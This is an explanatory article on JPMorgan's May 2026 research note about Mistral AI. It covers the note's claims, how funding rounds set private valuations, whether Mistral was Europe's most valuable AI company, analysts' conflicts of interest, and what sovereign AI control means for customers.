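# JPMorgan's May 2026 research note on Mistral AI: Europe's "most valuable AI company" and the market for sovereign AI

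## What JPMorgan published about Mistral in May 2026

Mistral AI is a French company that builds large AI models and sells them, mainly to businesses and governments, together with the computing power and engineering help to run them. In May 2026 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, initiated coverage of Mistral, meaning it published its first research report on the company and will keep following it. The bank called Mistral Europe's most valuable AI company. It also estimated that the market open to Mistral would reach roughly $430 billion by 2030, and tied that opportunity to sovereign AI, which is AI that stays under the control of the country or organisation using it.

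The note went to the bank's clients. Outsiders know it mainly through a short news article, Benzinga's *OpenAI And Anthropic Have A European Rival* (2026), which appeared on 12 May. By Benzinga's account, JPMorgan made these points:

- Mistral is Europe's most valuable AI company, and it is well placed as European corporations look for alternatives to foreign suppliers.
- Its total addressable market, meaning all the spending it could in principle compete for, will be about $430 billion by 2030. Most of that comes from enterprise AI spending and European demand for AI cloud services.
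- More than 60% of European enterprises plan to spend more on sovereign AI over the next two years.
- Annual recurring revenue (current contract revenue scaled up to a year) stood at about $400 million in February 2026, and enterprises supplied about 95% of revenue.
- Mistral has a large team of forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation to fit the product to its systems.
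- The company is moving into infrastructure, with a computing service called Mistral Compute, the purchase of the cloud platform Koyeb and a deployment of more than 13,000 Nvidia chips.
- The risks are competition from larger US companies, regulation in Europe and the uncertain economics of open-weight models, whose trained parameters users can download.

Benzinga's article does not name the analysts or explain how they reached the $430 billion figure. It does not split that figure between enterprise spending and cloud demand, specify whether the enterprise part covers Europe or the world, or give the share JPMorgan expects Mistral to win. It gives no valuation alongside the words "most valuable", and its single sentence on risks does not show how heavily the analysts weighed them.

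The press covered the bank's July 2025 note on OpenAI much more fully. Lichtenberg (2025), in *OpenAI faces an 'increasingly fragile moat,' JPMorgan says*, named its analysts, Brenda Duverce and Lula Sheena, and reported a market estimate of $700 billion or more by 2030 alongside a long list of doubts. Duverce and Sheena thought OpenAI's technical lead was getting harder to defend, forecast growing trouble over staff and lawsuits, and called the partnership with Microsoft "complicated". The Mistral note may contain similar criticism that Benzinga reduced to one sentence on risk.

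Much of what Benzinga relayed had been reported before May. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the Financial Times in February that annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year before, as The Decoder reported in *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. The chips match a data centre near Paris for which Mistral borrowed $830 million in March, according to Observer's *Arthur Mensch’s Mistral Is Europe’s Best Bet for Sovereign A.I* (2026). The survey figure resembles one from the consulting firm Accenture, which found in November 2025 that 60% of European organisations planned to invest more in sovereign AI within two years. The whole survey covered nearly 2,000 organisations in 28 countries, according to Irish Tech News. JPMorgan may have taken its "more than 60%" from Accenture, though nothing confirms this. If it did, the bank's figure is not independent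 evidence. The revenue figure probably came from Mensch, so it probably isn't independent either. The $430 billion estimate is JPMorgan's own.

### Mistral and its models

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mensch had worked on language models at Google DeepMind, and Lample and Lacroix had been researchers at Meta. The company's main investors include the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the American venture firms Lightspeed, General Catalyst and Andreessen Horowitz, and the chipmaker Nvidia. The French government also holds an indirect stake, as eNCA noted in *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026).

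Mistral's website offers its models, Forge for customising them, Studio for deploying them, and a cloud to run them on; customers can also use their own data centres. Buyers include the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, the insurer AXA, BMW, HSBC and TotalEnergies, and Mistral has partnerships with the governments of France, Germany, Luxembourg, Greece and Estonia. Around 60% of revenue came from Europe in early 2026. Mistral had more than 100 enterprise customers in February, and more than 125 customers by September, according to CNA's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. Revenue of $400 million from so few buyers suggests contracts averaging a few million dollars a year, which helps explain why Mistral can afford to send engineers to its clients.

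Mistral's business depends on foundation models. A developer trains a foundation model once, at great expense, on a very large and varied body of data. The same model can then do many tasks, such as answering questions, writing code or summarising contracts, with or without further training for each one. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Mistral Large 4, which the company presented in October 2026, has a trillion parameters and took two months to train, according to Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026).

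Whoever holds the weights can run the model, given enough computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models to themselves, and customers send their requests to servers that the supplier or one of its partners operates. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead. Users can then download them, run the model on their own machines and adapt it with their own data, within whatever limits the licence sets. Their data need not leave the building, and the supplier cannot switch off a copy that a customer already has. (Open weights do not make everything open. A developer can publish the weights and keep the training data secret.)

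Most of Mistral's models have open weights, according to *Kako je francuski Mistral mimo Amerike uspio izgraditi AI carstvo*, an April 2026 profile in Forbes Croatia, and Mistral's engineers will install and maintain them for clients. JPMorgan warned about the economics of open weights because a company that can run the model itself may never pay Mistral anything.

### Research on a company without a share price

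Banks have long employed analysts to study publicly listed companies. These analysts forecast earnings, rate the shares as buy, hold or sell (or the equivalent), and usually set a price target, which is the price they expect the shares to reach within a stated time. The bank's fund manager clients receive the research and often pay for it through trading commissions. Mistral has no listed shares, so much of this work does not apply to it.

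JPMorgan extended its research to private companies on 18 July 2025, starting with OpenAI. Hussein Malik, the bank's head of global research, said the new notes would carry no ratings, price targets or estimates, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Adds Private Firms to Research Starting With OpenAI* (2025). In an internal memo, he described the purpose as giving investor clients "structured information and tracking" and insight into how such companies affect their sectors, Reuters reported in *JPMorgan eyes new research frontier with coverage of private firms*. Citigroup and Morgan Stanley have made similar moves, partly to work out how unlisted competitors will affect the listed companies they already cover, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Era Pushes Old-School Stock Analysts Into Private Markets* (2025). A fund manager with shares in a European software firm, for example, may want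 to read about Mistral without intending to invest in it.

The Mistral note describes a company and does not advise anyone to buy at a given price. "Most valuable" is a ranking, and it doesn't show that JPMorgan thought Mistral's valuation was fair. The note also gives no price target that the bank could later be held to. When an analyst rates a listed share "buy" and expects it to reach €100, that claim can be checked against the market price, often within a year. The $430 billion estimate, as Benzinga reported it, comes with no forecast of Mistral's own sales, so it could be correct even if Mistral failed completely.

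The rule against estimates is looser than it sounds, though. In its OpenAI note, JPMorgan projected that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, could supply a quarter of OpenAI's revenue within five years. Lichtenberg also cites a projection of $174 billion in revenue by 2030 but doesn't make clear whose it was. Malik presumably meant to rule out the detailed earnings forecasts that go with a listed share, but not market sizes and other long-range guesses.

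### The bank's own interest

JPMorgan earns money from companies as well as from investors. When a company first sells shares on an exchange, in an initial public offering (IPO), it pays banks to underwrite the sale, which includes examining the business, helping set the price and finding buyers. Research helps a bank win that work. In surveys on IPOs of the 1990s, about 75% of executives named the quality of the research department and the reputation of the bank's analyst as key factors in choosing a lead underwriter, according to Michaely and Womack's 1999 study, *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*. Analysts who helped bring in such deals could expect bonuses two to four times those of analysts who did not.

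Mistral is a plausible future client of JPMorgan. On 17 November 2026 Mensch told a conference in California that the company would not list its shares in 2026 but was "definitely getting ready for it", eNCA reported. He called Europe the natural place for a listing because Mistral's headquarters and most of its investors are there, according to Boursorama (2026). JPMorgan's analysts could foresee a listing when they wrote in May, but the prospect was more distant then. Mensch had said in February that Mistral could borrow what it needed and did not have to go public that year. In September the chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, said that the timing was "still up in the air" and that no discussions were under way, according to CNA.

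Michaely and Womack measured how analysts behave when their bank does have such a client. They collected the recommendations that analysts issued on 391 American companies in the year after each went public in 1990 or 1991. Of 214 "buy" recommendations, 112 came from the bank that had led the offering and 102 from other brokers. Over the twelve months from the recommendation, the lead banks' picks returned an average of 5.3 percentage points less than listed companies of similar size, while the other brokers' picks returned 13.1 points more. In the thirty days before the recommendation, the lead banks' picks had trailed similar-sized companies by 1.6 points, while the others had beaten them by 4.1 points. That fits the suspicion that the lead banks were trying to prop up offerings that had gone badly.

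Stocks recommended by their underwriters returned less than those recommended by outsiders, even though an underwriter has studied the company closely and should know more about it. Differences in skill between banks do not explain the gap, because 12 of 14 brokerage firms did better with their recommendations on other banks' clients than with those on their own. Investors seem to have discounted the underwriters' advice a little. Prices rose 2.7% around an underwriter's recommendation and 4.4% around an outsider's, but the difference is not statistically significant. The reason for the underwriters' excessive optimism is less clear. Their analysts may have been under pressure, or companies may have hired banks whose analysts already sincerely admired them.

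These findings apply to the Mistral note only by analogy. Michaely and Womack studied explicit advice to buy listed shares, from banks that had already earned a fee on them, and could check that advice against later prices. The Mistral note makes no recommendation, and there is no share price to check one against. The rules have also changed since their study. In 2003 and 2004 twelve banks, including JPMorgan, entered a $1.5 billion settlement with the US authorities over favourable research that had helped them win banking business, as Stempel (2025) recalled in *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*. The settlement set terms for keeping analysts and investment bankers apart. In December 2025, five months before the Mistral note, the US Securities and Exchange Commission agreed to end those terms for the banks still under them, according to the SEC's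 *Global Research Analyst Settlement*. A federal court has approved the change. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, keeps its own rule on analysts' conflicts of interest.

*Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) comes closer to Mistral's situation because it takes into account pressure from potential clients, whose business a bank may hope to win, as well as current ones.

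It is unclear whether JPMorgan already does business with Mistral. Observer names only Bpifrance and HSBC among the lenders of March 2026. CNA names PSG Equity, Samsung and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund as the lead investors of September, but not the other investors or any advisers. Bank research normally ends with a list of the bank's dealings with the company, but Benzinga's article does not reproduce one. Banks can earn fees from AI companies before they go public, and JPMorgan has already worked for a competitor of Mistral. It and Goldman Sachs helped Cohere, a Canadian model developer, raise $500 million, according to Clark in *Why Some AI Startups Are Tapping Investment Banks*.

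## What "most valuable" means, and whether it was true of Mistral

Mistral's latest valuation was eight months old when JPMorgan's note came out. In September 2025, investors bought shares at a price that valued the company at €11.7 billion. At the spring 2026 exchange rate, that was nearly $14 billion, the figure given in Ostrovsky's *Mistral* (2026), a profile Time published on 30 April.

No other independent European developer of general-purpose AI models had a higher valuation than Mistral. But Helsing in Munich, Nscale in London and Nebius in Amsterdam, which sell other AI products or the computing power behind them, were valued more highly. Mistral was therefore "Europe's most valuable AI company" only under a fairly narrow definition of "AI company". The comparison is also inexact, because a private company's valuation is a rougher measure than a stock-market value.

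### How a funding round produces a valuation

A private company has no daily share price, so its valuation usually comes from its funding rounds, in which investors buy new shares at an agreed price. Multiplying that price by the total number of shares, including the new ones, gives the post-money valuation. The share count is normally "fully diluted", which means it includes employees' stock options and similar rights as if their holders had already converted them into shares. Subtracting the money raised from the post-money valuation gives the pre-money valuation, the company's value before the investment.

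Mistral's round of September 2025 raised €1.7 billion at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Mistral AI Raises €1.7B in Series C Funding Led by ASML*. The pre-money valuation was therefore €10 billion. To see how the parts fit together, suppose that Mistral had 100 million shares before the round (a made-up number that does not affect the result):

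- €10 billion divided by 100 million shares gives a price of €100 a share.
- At that price €1.7 billion buys 17 million new shares, which brings the total to 117 million.
- 117 million shares at €100 each come to €11.7 billion.
- ASML paid €1.3 billion of the money, so it gets 13 million shares, or 11.1% of the total.

The last figure matches the fully diluted stake of about 11% that ASML (2025) announced. Conversely, a price of €1.3 billion for 11.1% of the company implies a valuation of €11.7 billion.

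Mistral has had five main rounds:

| Date | Round | Lead investor | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Seed | Lightspeed | $112 million | $260 million |
| December 2023 | Series A | Andreessen Horowitz | €385 million | $2 billion |
| June 2024 | Series B | General Catalyst | €600 million | about €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 | Series C | ASML | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion |
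| September 2026 | Series D | Samsung Electronics | €3 billion | €21.3 billion |

Invezz's *Mistral AI secures €1.7 billion as ASML becomes top backer* (2025) notes that the seed investors invested before Mistral had released any product. It also mentions a convertible investment of $16.3 million, which is too small to matter here. Mistral gave its September 2026 valuation as "more than €21 billion", while Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) gives the more exact figure of €21.3 billion.

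Post-money valuations include the cash raised in a round, so their growth overstates the gain for existing shareholders. Mistral's valuation rose by 82% between its last two rounds, from €11.7 billion to €21.3 billion, but €3 billion of the second figure was cash the new investors had just paid in. Without that cash, the company was valued at €18.3 billion, so a share bought in September 2025 had gained at most about 56% a year later, and less if Mistral issued other shares in between, for instance to employees. Mistral's borrowing, such as the March 2026 loan for its data centre, is not counted directly in these valuations because lenders do not buy shares.

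The September 2026 round was the largest sale of new shares by any European technology company, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The asset manager BlackRock, the private equity firm Advent and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg bought shares for the first time, alongside Samsung and its two co-leads. Mistral named 23 investors, and JPMorgan was not among them. That removes one possible conflict of interest for this round, though it doesn't rule out loans or advisory work.

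### Why a valuation is not a market capitalisation

A listed company's market capitalisation is also its share price times its number of shares, but the price comes about differently. Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, is based in Amsterdam and listed on the Nasdaq in New York. Investors trade its shares all day, and someone who thinks the price is too high can sell, or borrow shares and bet on a fall. Mistral's price in September 2025 came from a single negotiation, and one buyer supplied about three-quarters of the money.

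ASML wanted more than a financial return. Along with the investment, it announced a long-term agreement to explore using Mistral's models in its products, research and operations. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which gives ASML an advisory role. A company that expects such benefits may pay more for shares than a fund that only hopes to resell them. But DST Global, Andreessen Horowitz, Index Ventures and other financial investors took part in the same round, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, a gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). Their participation is only partial evidence that ASML didn't overpay, because they already owned shares and a high valuation made those look better.

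A company's valuation sometimes rests on the sale of a small part of it. Shrivastava reported for Forbes that ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic speech, doubled its valuation to $22 billion in the autumn of 2026 through a $300 million share sale involving its employees. Those shares amounted to about 1.4% of the company. Nobody offered $22 billion for all of it, and a buyer might have paid more or less than that. A takeover is firmer evidence because the buyer pays for the whole company. Shrivastava also reported that Nvidia agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, which has three French founders and runs a platform for sharing open models. The French technology publication FW.MEDIA (2026) similarly cautions in its own ranking of European companies that a private valuation records only the price at which some investors made a deal at one moment.

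A valuation from a funding round may also be long out of date. Mistral's stayed at €11.7 billion for a year, from one September to the next, because no new round replaced it. Over roughly the same period, Nebius's market capitalisation rose from $15.7 billion at the start of September 2025 to $28.9 billion a month later and $29.6 billion on 7 April 2026, according to *NBIS Market Capitalization Overview* (2026), a page of the brokerage Public. By the middle of June it had reached $80 billion (TickerLeague, 2026). It then fell by more than 60%, to about $30 billion in early December. Investors' opinion of Mistral must have changed in those months too, but there was no public figure to show it.

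A market price can be wrong too. Morningstar's *This European AI Cloud Stock Is Up Over 300% for the Year* (2026) reports that its analyst Javier Correonero considered Nebius shares overvalued when the company's market capitalisation was about $55 billion. But a market price at least responds to news. Nebius shares fell 11.5% on 4 December 2026, while Mistral's official valuation stayed the same. Nebius had announced nothing that day, but the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was falling short of its revenue target, and AktienCheck's *Nebius Aktie* (2026) explains the fall as part of a general sell-off of companies that rent out computing power for AI.

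### Shares with special rights

Post-money valuations also run high because a start-up's shares do not all carry the same rights. Most listed companies have one main class of share, each with the same claim on the company's money, but start-ups issue a new class in almost every funding round. Investors usually receive preferred shares, which carry protections that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. The most common is the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company at a low price.

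Suppose, for illustration, that ASML has such a right and no one else does. If a buyer took over Mistral for €20 billion, ASML would treat its shares as ordinary ones and collect 11.1% of the price, about €2.2 billion. If the buyer paid only €5 billion, 11.1% would be €556 million, so ASML would instead use its right to take back the full €1.3 billion it invested, leaving €3.7 billion for all the other shareholders. ASML's shares are therefore worth more than ordinary shares today, because they would return as much in the first sale and much more in the second. The post-money calculation ignores this difference and applies the price of the best-protected shares to every share in the company.

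The size of the error depends on the contracts. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, estimated it for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. From the companies' certificates of incorporation, legal documents that set out what each class of share can claim, they reconstructed how shareholders would divide the money if the company did well or badly. They then applied the mathematics that traders use to price stock options to find the value of the whole company at which the newest shares, with their protections, would be worth exactly what investors paid. From that value they calculated what every other class of share was worth.

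On average the reported valuations were 48% above the model's fair value, which means fair value was about a third below the reported figure. Of the 135 valuations, 14 were more than twice fair value. A late draft of the same paper, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019), also reports that ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%, and that 65 of the companies would have dropped below $1 billion after the correction. Some of the protections were strong. In 30% of the companies the latest investors would be paid before all others, in 24% they could veto a stock-market listing at a low price, and in 15% they were guaranteed a return if the company listed.

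Square, a payments company, shows how far a post-money valuation can exceed a company's fair value. In October 2014 it sold 9.7 million preferred shares at $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by all 388 million fully diluted shares gave a post-money valuation of $6 billion, which the financial press reported as what Square was worth. But the new investors had a contractual right to at least $15.46 a share in a takeover and at least $18.56 in a listing, ahead of everyone else. An earlier version of the study, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), put Square's fair value at $2.2 billion. A year after the sale, Square listed its shares at $9. The 2014 investors received enough extra shares to have $18.56 worth for each one they had bought, which diluted the other owners' stakes.

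A company's reported valuation can rise while its value falls. SpaceX sold shares in August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches, at a reported valuation 36% higher than in its previous round. It had promised the buyers twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value had fallen by 67%.

Applying the average to Mistral would reduce its valuation from €11.7 billion to about €7.9 billion, but that is too crude to use as an estimate. The overstatement ranged from 5% to 250% in the 2017 version of the study, the companies were American, and the results depend on the model's assumptions. Neither ASML nor Mistral disclosed the terms of the shares in its announcement. A start-up that many investors want to own can often refuse harsh terms, and Mistral may have been in that position in 2025.

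Helsing and Nscale are private companies like Mistral, so their valuations are probably also too high, by amounts that outsiders can't compare. A lead of a few per cent between them therefore means very little. Nebius has an ordinary stock-market value, and correcting Mistral's valuation for special rights could only put Mistral further behind.

### Who stood above Mistral in May 2026

Helsing was the closest case. Founded in 2021, it began by selling AI software that analyses battlefield data, and has since moved into strike drones, autonomous submarines and plans for unmanned aircraft. Defense News reported that a funding round in June 2025 valued it at €12 billion. That is €300 million, or about 2.6%, more than Mistral's valuation three months later. Private valuations are only a loose guide to what a company would sell for, so the two were effectively level.

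On 11 May 2026, the day before Benzinga published its report on the JPMorgan note, the Financial Times reported that Helsing was in advanced talks to raise $1.2 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion. SiliconANGLE's *German defense tech startup Helsing in talks over $1.2B funding round* (2026) relayed the details, including that investors wanted several times more shares than Helsing was offering. At the exchange rate in that article, Mistral's €11.7 billion valuation was about $13.8 billion, so Helsing would be worth about 30% more. JPMorgan's analysts had presumably finished writing by then, and the deal was not yet final, but Helsing was already slightly ahead on completed rounds alone.

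Nscale, a British company that builds and runs data centres for AI, raised money in March 2026 at a valuation of $14.6 billion. That is about 6% more than Mistral's, and the difference is again too small to mean much.

Nebius was worth more than three times as much as Mistral in mid-May. Its shares closed at $179.11 on 12 May, according to RTTNews' *Nebius surges 15% on Q1 results, new AI factory plans* (2026), and it had 253.9 million shares outstanding at the end of March (Nebius, 2026), which gives a market capitalisation of about $45.5 billion. Even in early April, when its market capitalisation was $29.6 billion, Nebius was worth more than twice as much as Mistral.

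So the label was false if "AI company" covers any European business whose main product is AI or the means to run it. JPMorgan may have meant something narrower. Benzinga quotes no definition, and its article could easily have omitted a qualifier from the note, such as "private" or "model developer". The analysts may also have repeated a common description without ranking the companies themselves. École Polytechnique, where Mensch and Lample studied, had called Mistral the most valuable AI start-up in Europe in September 2025, three months after Helsing's round. Invezz called it Europe's most valuable technology company that same month, which was far from true.

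### What counts as a European AI company

There are decent reasons for leaving Helsing out. Much of its business is weapons. The German military has given it a €269 million contract for strike drones, with an option to spend up to €1.46 billion. A bank or car maker cannot buy a model from Helsing to summarise documents. The $430 billion market that JPMorgan described consists mainly of enterprise AI and cloud services, where strike drones have no obvious place. Investors do see Helsing as an AI company, though, and Tech.eu's *European defencetech leader Helsing secures $1.8B Series E at $18B valuation* introduces it as Europe's leading one in defence.

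Leaving out Nebius and Nscale is harder to reconcile with the rest of the note, because JPMorgan used a broader notion of AI to measure Mistral's market than to rank its competitors. The bank counted European demand for AI cloud services as a main part of that market, and treated Mistral Compute and the purchase of Koyeb as points in Mistral's favour. Nebius and Nscale both sell computing power and neither is known for its own models, so one can fairly say that they supply AI companies without being AI companies themselves, although Nebius calls itself "the AI cloud company". But if renting out chips is part of Mistral's business as an AI company, then the firms that already do so on a larger scale belong in the comparison.

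ASML and SAP are both far larger than Mistral and have ties to AI, but few people would call either an AI company. ASML, Mistral's largest outside investor in 2025, had a market capitalisation of $704 billion in October 2026, according to Pires (2026), in *IA e finanças dominam startups mais valiosas da Europa*. That is about 29 times Mistral's valuation at the time. The makers of advanced AI chips depend on ASML's machines, and much of its growth comes from AI. SAP, the German supplier of business software, builds AI into its products for accounts, stock and payroll. Both companies would have a business without AI, though a definition based on dependence on AI demand would include ASML.

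Google DeepMind would be Mistral's most serious rival for the title if it were an independent company. It has its headquarters in London, employs many of the world's best-known AI researchers and develops Gemini, one of the leading families of models. But Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and it is now a division of Google's American parent company, Alphabet, which owns its profits and has the final say over its decisions. DeepMind has no shares or valuation of its own, so it can't be included in a ranking of companies by value, though it would belong in a ranking of AI laboratories in Europe.

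Even an independent firm's nationality can be unclear. Pires calls ElevenLabs Polish; its founders are Polish and its headquarters are in New York and London. Fluidstack, which builds data centres, started in Britain and moved its headquarters from London to New York in December 2025. Pires calls it British, though Shrivastava notes that all three of its European founders now live in New York. Nebius has its headquarters in the Netherlands and is listed in America. For its own ranking, FW.MEDIA asks whether a company's decision-making remains mainly in Europe, and it counts ElevenLabs as European on that basis. This test is more useful than the founders' passports or the stock exchange, though it takes some judgement to apply. A test based on ownership would be stricter. One source told the Financial Times that Helsing would stay almost 80% European-owned after its new funding round. Mistral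 easily passes the decision-making test, even with American and Korean shareholders.

ElevenLabs was worth about $11 billion in May, half its later valuation, so none of this affected Mistral's place at the time, though it does affect how secure the "most valuable" label is.

JPMorgan was right if the comparison includes only private companies that are independent of any larger group, make their decisions in Europe, and develop general-purpose models as their main product.

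Mistral easily came first on that reading, which is a natural one for a note about a European competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic. But it also leaves Mistral with few rivals, because developing general-purpose models costs so much that only a handful of independent European companies have tried.

Mistral was valued far below its American rivals. Anthropic raised money in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, the figure given in Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, and OpenAI raised money in March at $852 billion. Those valuations were about 27 and 62 times Mistral's at the time of JPMorgan's note.

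### The ranking at the end of 2026

Helsing closed its round on 13 July 2026, raising $1.8 billion at the expected valuation of $18 billion. Mistral's €11.7 billion valuation was then worth about $13.4 billion, so Helsing led by a third for the next eight weeks. Coulter (2026) reported in *Helsing raises $1.8bn backed by Goldman and Lightspeed* that JPMorganChase was one of the backers in that round. The investment came two months after the note and probably from a different part of the bank, so it isn't evidence of what the analysts knew in May. If anything, it gives the bank a reason to praise Helsing, whereas the note called Mistral Europe's "most valuable AI company".

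Mistral's own round in September reversed the order. These are the latest prices as of early December, with Mistral's valuation converted at the September exchange rate:

| Company | Headquarters | Main business | Value | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | Amsterdam | Computing power for AI | about $30 billion | 4 December 2026 |
| Mistral | Paris | General-purpose models | $24.3 billion | September 2026 |
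| ElevenLabs | New York and London | Synthetic speech | $22 billion | Autumn 2026 |
| Helsing | Munich | Military software and drones | $18 billion | July 2026 |
| Fluidstack | New York | Data centres | above $18 billion | Summer 2026 |
| Nscale | London | Data centres for AI | $14.6 billion | March 2026 |
| Lovable | Stockholm | Building websites and apps with AI | above $13.3 billion | August 2026 |

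Mistral is now Europe's most valuable private AI company, even on a broad definition of AI. CTech noted in September that it ranks second among European technology companies as a whole. Revolut, the British financial company, ranks first at about $115 billion, nearly five times Mistral's value.

Mistral's valuation is only about 10% above ElevenLabs's, and part of that gap depends on the euro. Infobae's *Nebius eleva un 12% el beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026) used a rate of about $1.11 to the euro in mid-November, against $1.14 in September. At the November rate, Mistral's €21.3 billion comes to $23.7 billion, so the exchange rate alone cuts the gap from $2.3 billion to $1.7 billion. If ElevenLabs is counted as American, Mistral's closest rival is Helsing.

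Nebius is still worth more than Mistral, but by a much smaller margin than in May. It had 292.9 million shares at the end of September (Nebius, 2026), and AktienCheck gives the closing price on 4 December as $101.65, for a market value of $29.8 billion. Another AktienCheck article puts the market value that day at about $34 billion, perhaps because it counts more shares. On the lower figure, Nebius would fall below Mistral's September valuation if its share price dropped about 18%, to about $83. Its shares fell by about that much in a single morning in November, after it published its third-quarter results.

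## What sovereign AI means, and how far Mistral supplies it

JPMorgan tied Mistral's market to sovereign AI, but people use the term for different kinds of control. A bank may want its data to stay in Europe, or a supplier that foreign governments cannot give orders to, or a model that nobody else can switch off. Mistral can offer all three to customers who run a downloaded model on their own machines. Customers who use the same model through Microsoft's cloud get less of this control, and all customers still depend on American chips.

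### Competing definitions

Observer defines sovereign AI as the ability of a company or country to develop and deploy AI systems independently, including the data, infrastructure, models and computing power involved. Read strictly, this requires self-sufficiency, which no European country has, because the leading AI chips are American designs. The Straits Times' *Mistral expands Singapore operations with science hub to tap demand* defines it more narrowly, as the ability of a company or government to control access to the models it uses, adapt them to its needs and build its own tools on them. A bank could meet this narrower definition with a model it did not develop and chips it did not make.

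The European Commission, the EU's executive, has gone into the most detail. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) scores companies that bid to supply cloud services to EU institutions on eight sovereignty objectives. The supply chain counts for 20% of the score. Strategic sovereignty (mainly ownership and financing), operations, and technology count for 15% each. Law, security, and data and AI count for 10% each, and environmental sustainability counts for 5%.

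Officials use these objectives in two ways. They first give the bidder a level from 0 to 4 on each objective. At level 0, companies outside the EU have exclusive control. At level 2, EU law is enforceable but important foreign dependencies remain, and at level 4 there are no critical foreign dependencies. A bidder that falls below the required level on any objective is rejected.

Officials then calculate an overall score by multiplying the share of available points the bidder earned on each objective by that objective's weight and adding up the results. For example, a supplier running on American chips might get half marks for supply chain and technology, the two objectives that cover hardware, and full marks for everything else. It would score 10 + 7.5 + 65 = 82.5%. The supplier would lose points for the chips but would not be excluded unless officials had set a high minimum level for those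 objectives. The European Commission used the system to award a €180 million contract to four providers in April 2026, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026).

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a law with a different scale. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) notes that three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, and warns that foreign decisions could interrupt their services. The law would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels, which Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington, summarises:

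- **Level 1:** The provider keeps its infrastructure and its customers' data in the EU.
- **Level 2:** The staff are in the EU too, and a provider under foreign control must have measures in place to stop foreign authorities from reading the data or disrupting the service.
- **Level 3:** The provider is under European ownership and control, unless the Commission has recognised its home country as safe.
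- **Level 4:** There is no exception for recognised countries, and nobody outside the EU has effective control over the software.

Nearly all public-sector cloud contracts would need at least level 1, though the Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) exclude hardware, including chips, from the criteria for the four levels. Public bodies comparing bids would still have to treat the use of European hardware as a minor point in a supplier's favour. Eight months earlier, the Commission had given the supply chain the largest weight in its own purchasing. It probably left hardware out of the levels because a requirement for European AI chips would leave public bodies with almost nothing to buy.

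Mistral has proposed its own criteria in a policy paper for European lawmakers. It wants public buyers in strategic sectors to prefer "European-controlled companies", which would need to have their seat and substantial operations in the EU and be free from decisive influence by any person or company from outside it. For computing infrastructure, data would also have to stay in the EU and Europeans would have to hold a majority of the voting rights. These criteria concern the supplier much more than the customer's control over the technology. Mistral has an obvious interest in them, because they would put American rivals at a disadvantage without penalising Mistral for using American chips.

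### Five kinds of control

The definitions mix several questions that can have different answers for the same product:

- **Where is the data?** Data residency means that storage and processing take place in a particular country or region.
- **Whose law applies?** An American company must obey American law even if its servers are in Frankfurt. The CLOUD Act, for instance, lets US authorities demand data that such a company stores abroad.
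- **Who owns the computers?** The owner decides who may use them and for how long.
- **Who holds the weights?** The supplier may keep them to itself, or the customer may have a copy too.
- **Who can cut off access?** This may be the supplier, a cloud company or a government with power over either.

Data residency answers only the first question. It matters for privacy, but it doesn't protect a customer whose supplier stops the service.

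Self-sufficiency goes well beyond all five, because it would also require a country to train its own models and make its own chips. A bank can have a lot of control over its AI without being based in such a country.

Buying from a European supplier mainly changes which law applies. A French supplier that runs the model on its own servers can still raise prices, go bankrupt or end the contract. Mistral also sells sovereign AI outside Europe, where it is a foreign company. In August 2026 it announced a partnership with HUMAIN for Saudi Arabia and the wider Middle East, which Mistral (2026) described as part of its effort to expand sovereign AI through local computing capacity. In November it opened a regional headquarters in Singapore. Customers in these regions can't gain sovereignty by buying European, so Mistral has to offer them control over the model and the machines.

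### What a bank would control

Imagine a German bank that wants a language model to summarise loan files. EU rules on the financial sector's digital resilience already oblige it to investigate the cloud providers it uses. It could get a model in four main ways:

| | Data | Foreign law that reaches the service | Computers | Weights | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model through an API | Supplier's servers, possibly in the US | American | Supplier or its cloud partner | Supplier | Supplier, cloud partner or US government |
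| US model in a European data centre | Europe | American | Usually a US cloud company | Supplier | Supplier, cloud company or US government |
| Downloaded Chinese model | Bank's own servers | None directly | Bank | Bank has a copy | Bank or European authorities |
| Mistral model on the bank's servers | Bank's own servers | None directly | Bank | Bank has a copy | Bank or European authorities |

An API (application programming interface) lets the bank's software send requests to a model running elsewhere. Moving that model to a European data centre brings the data closer and may satisfy a data residency rule, but it changes little else. The American supplier still controls the weights, and the US government can still give the supplier orders.

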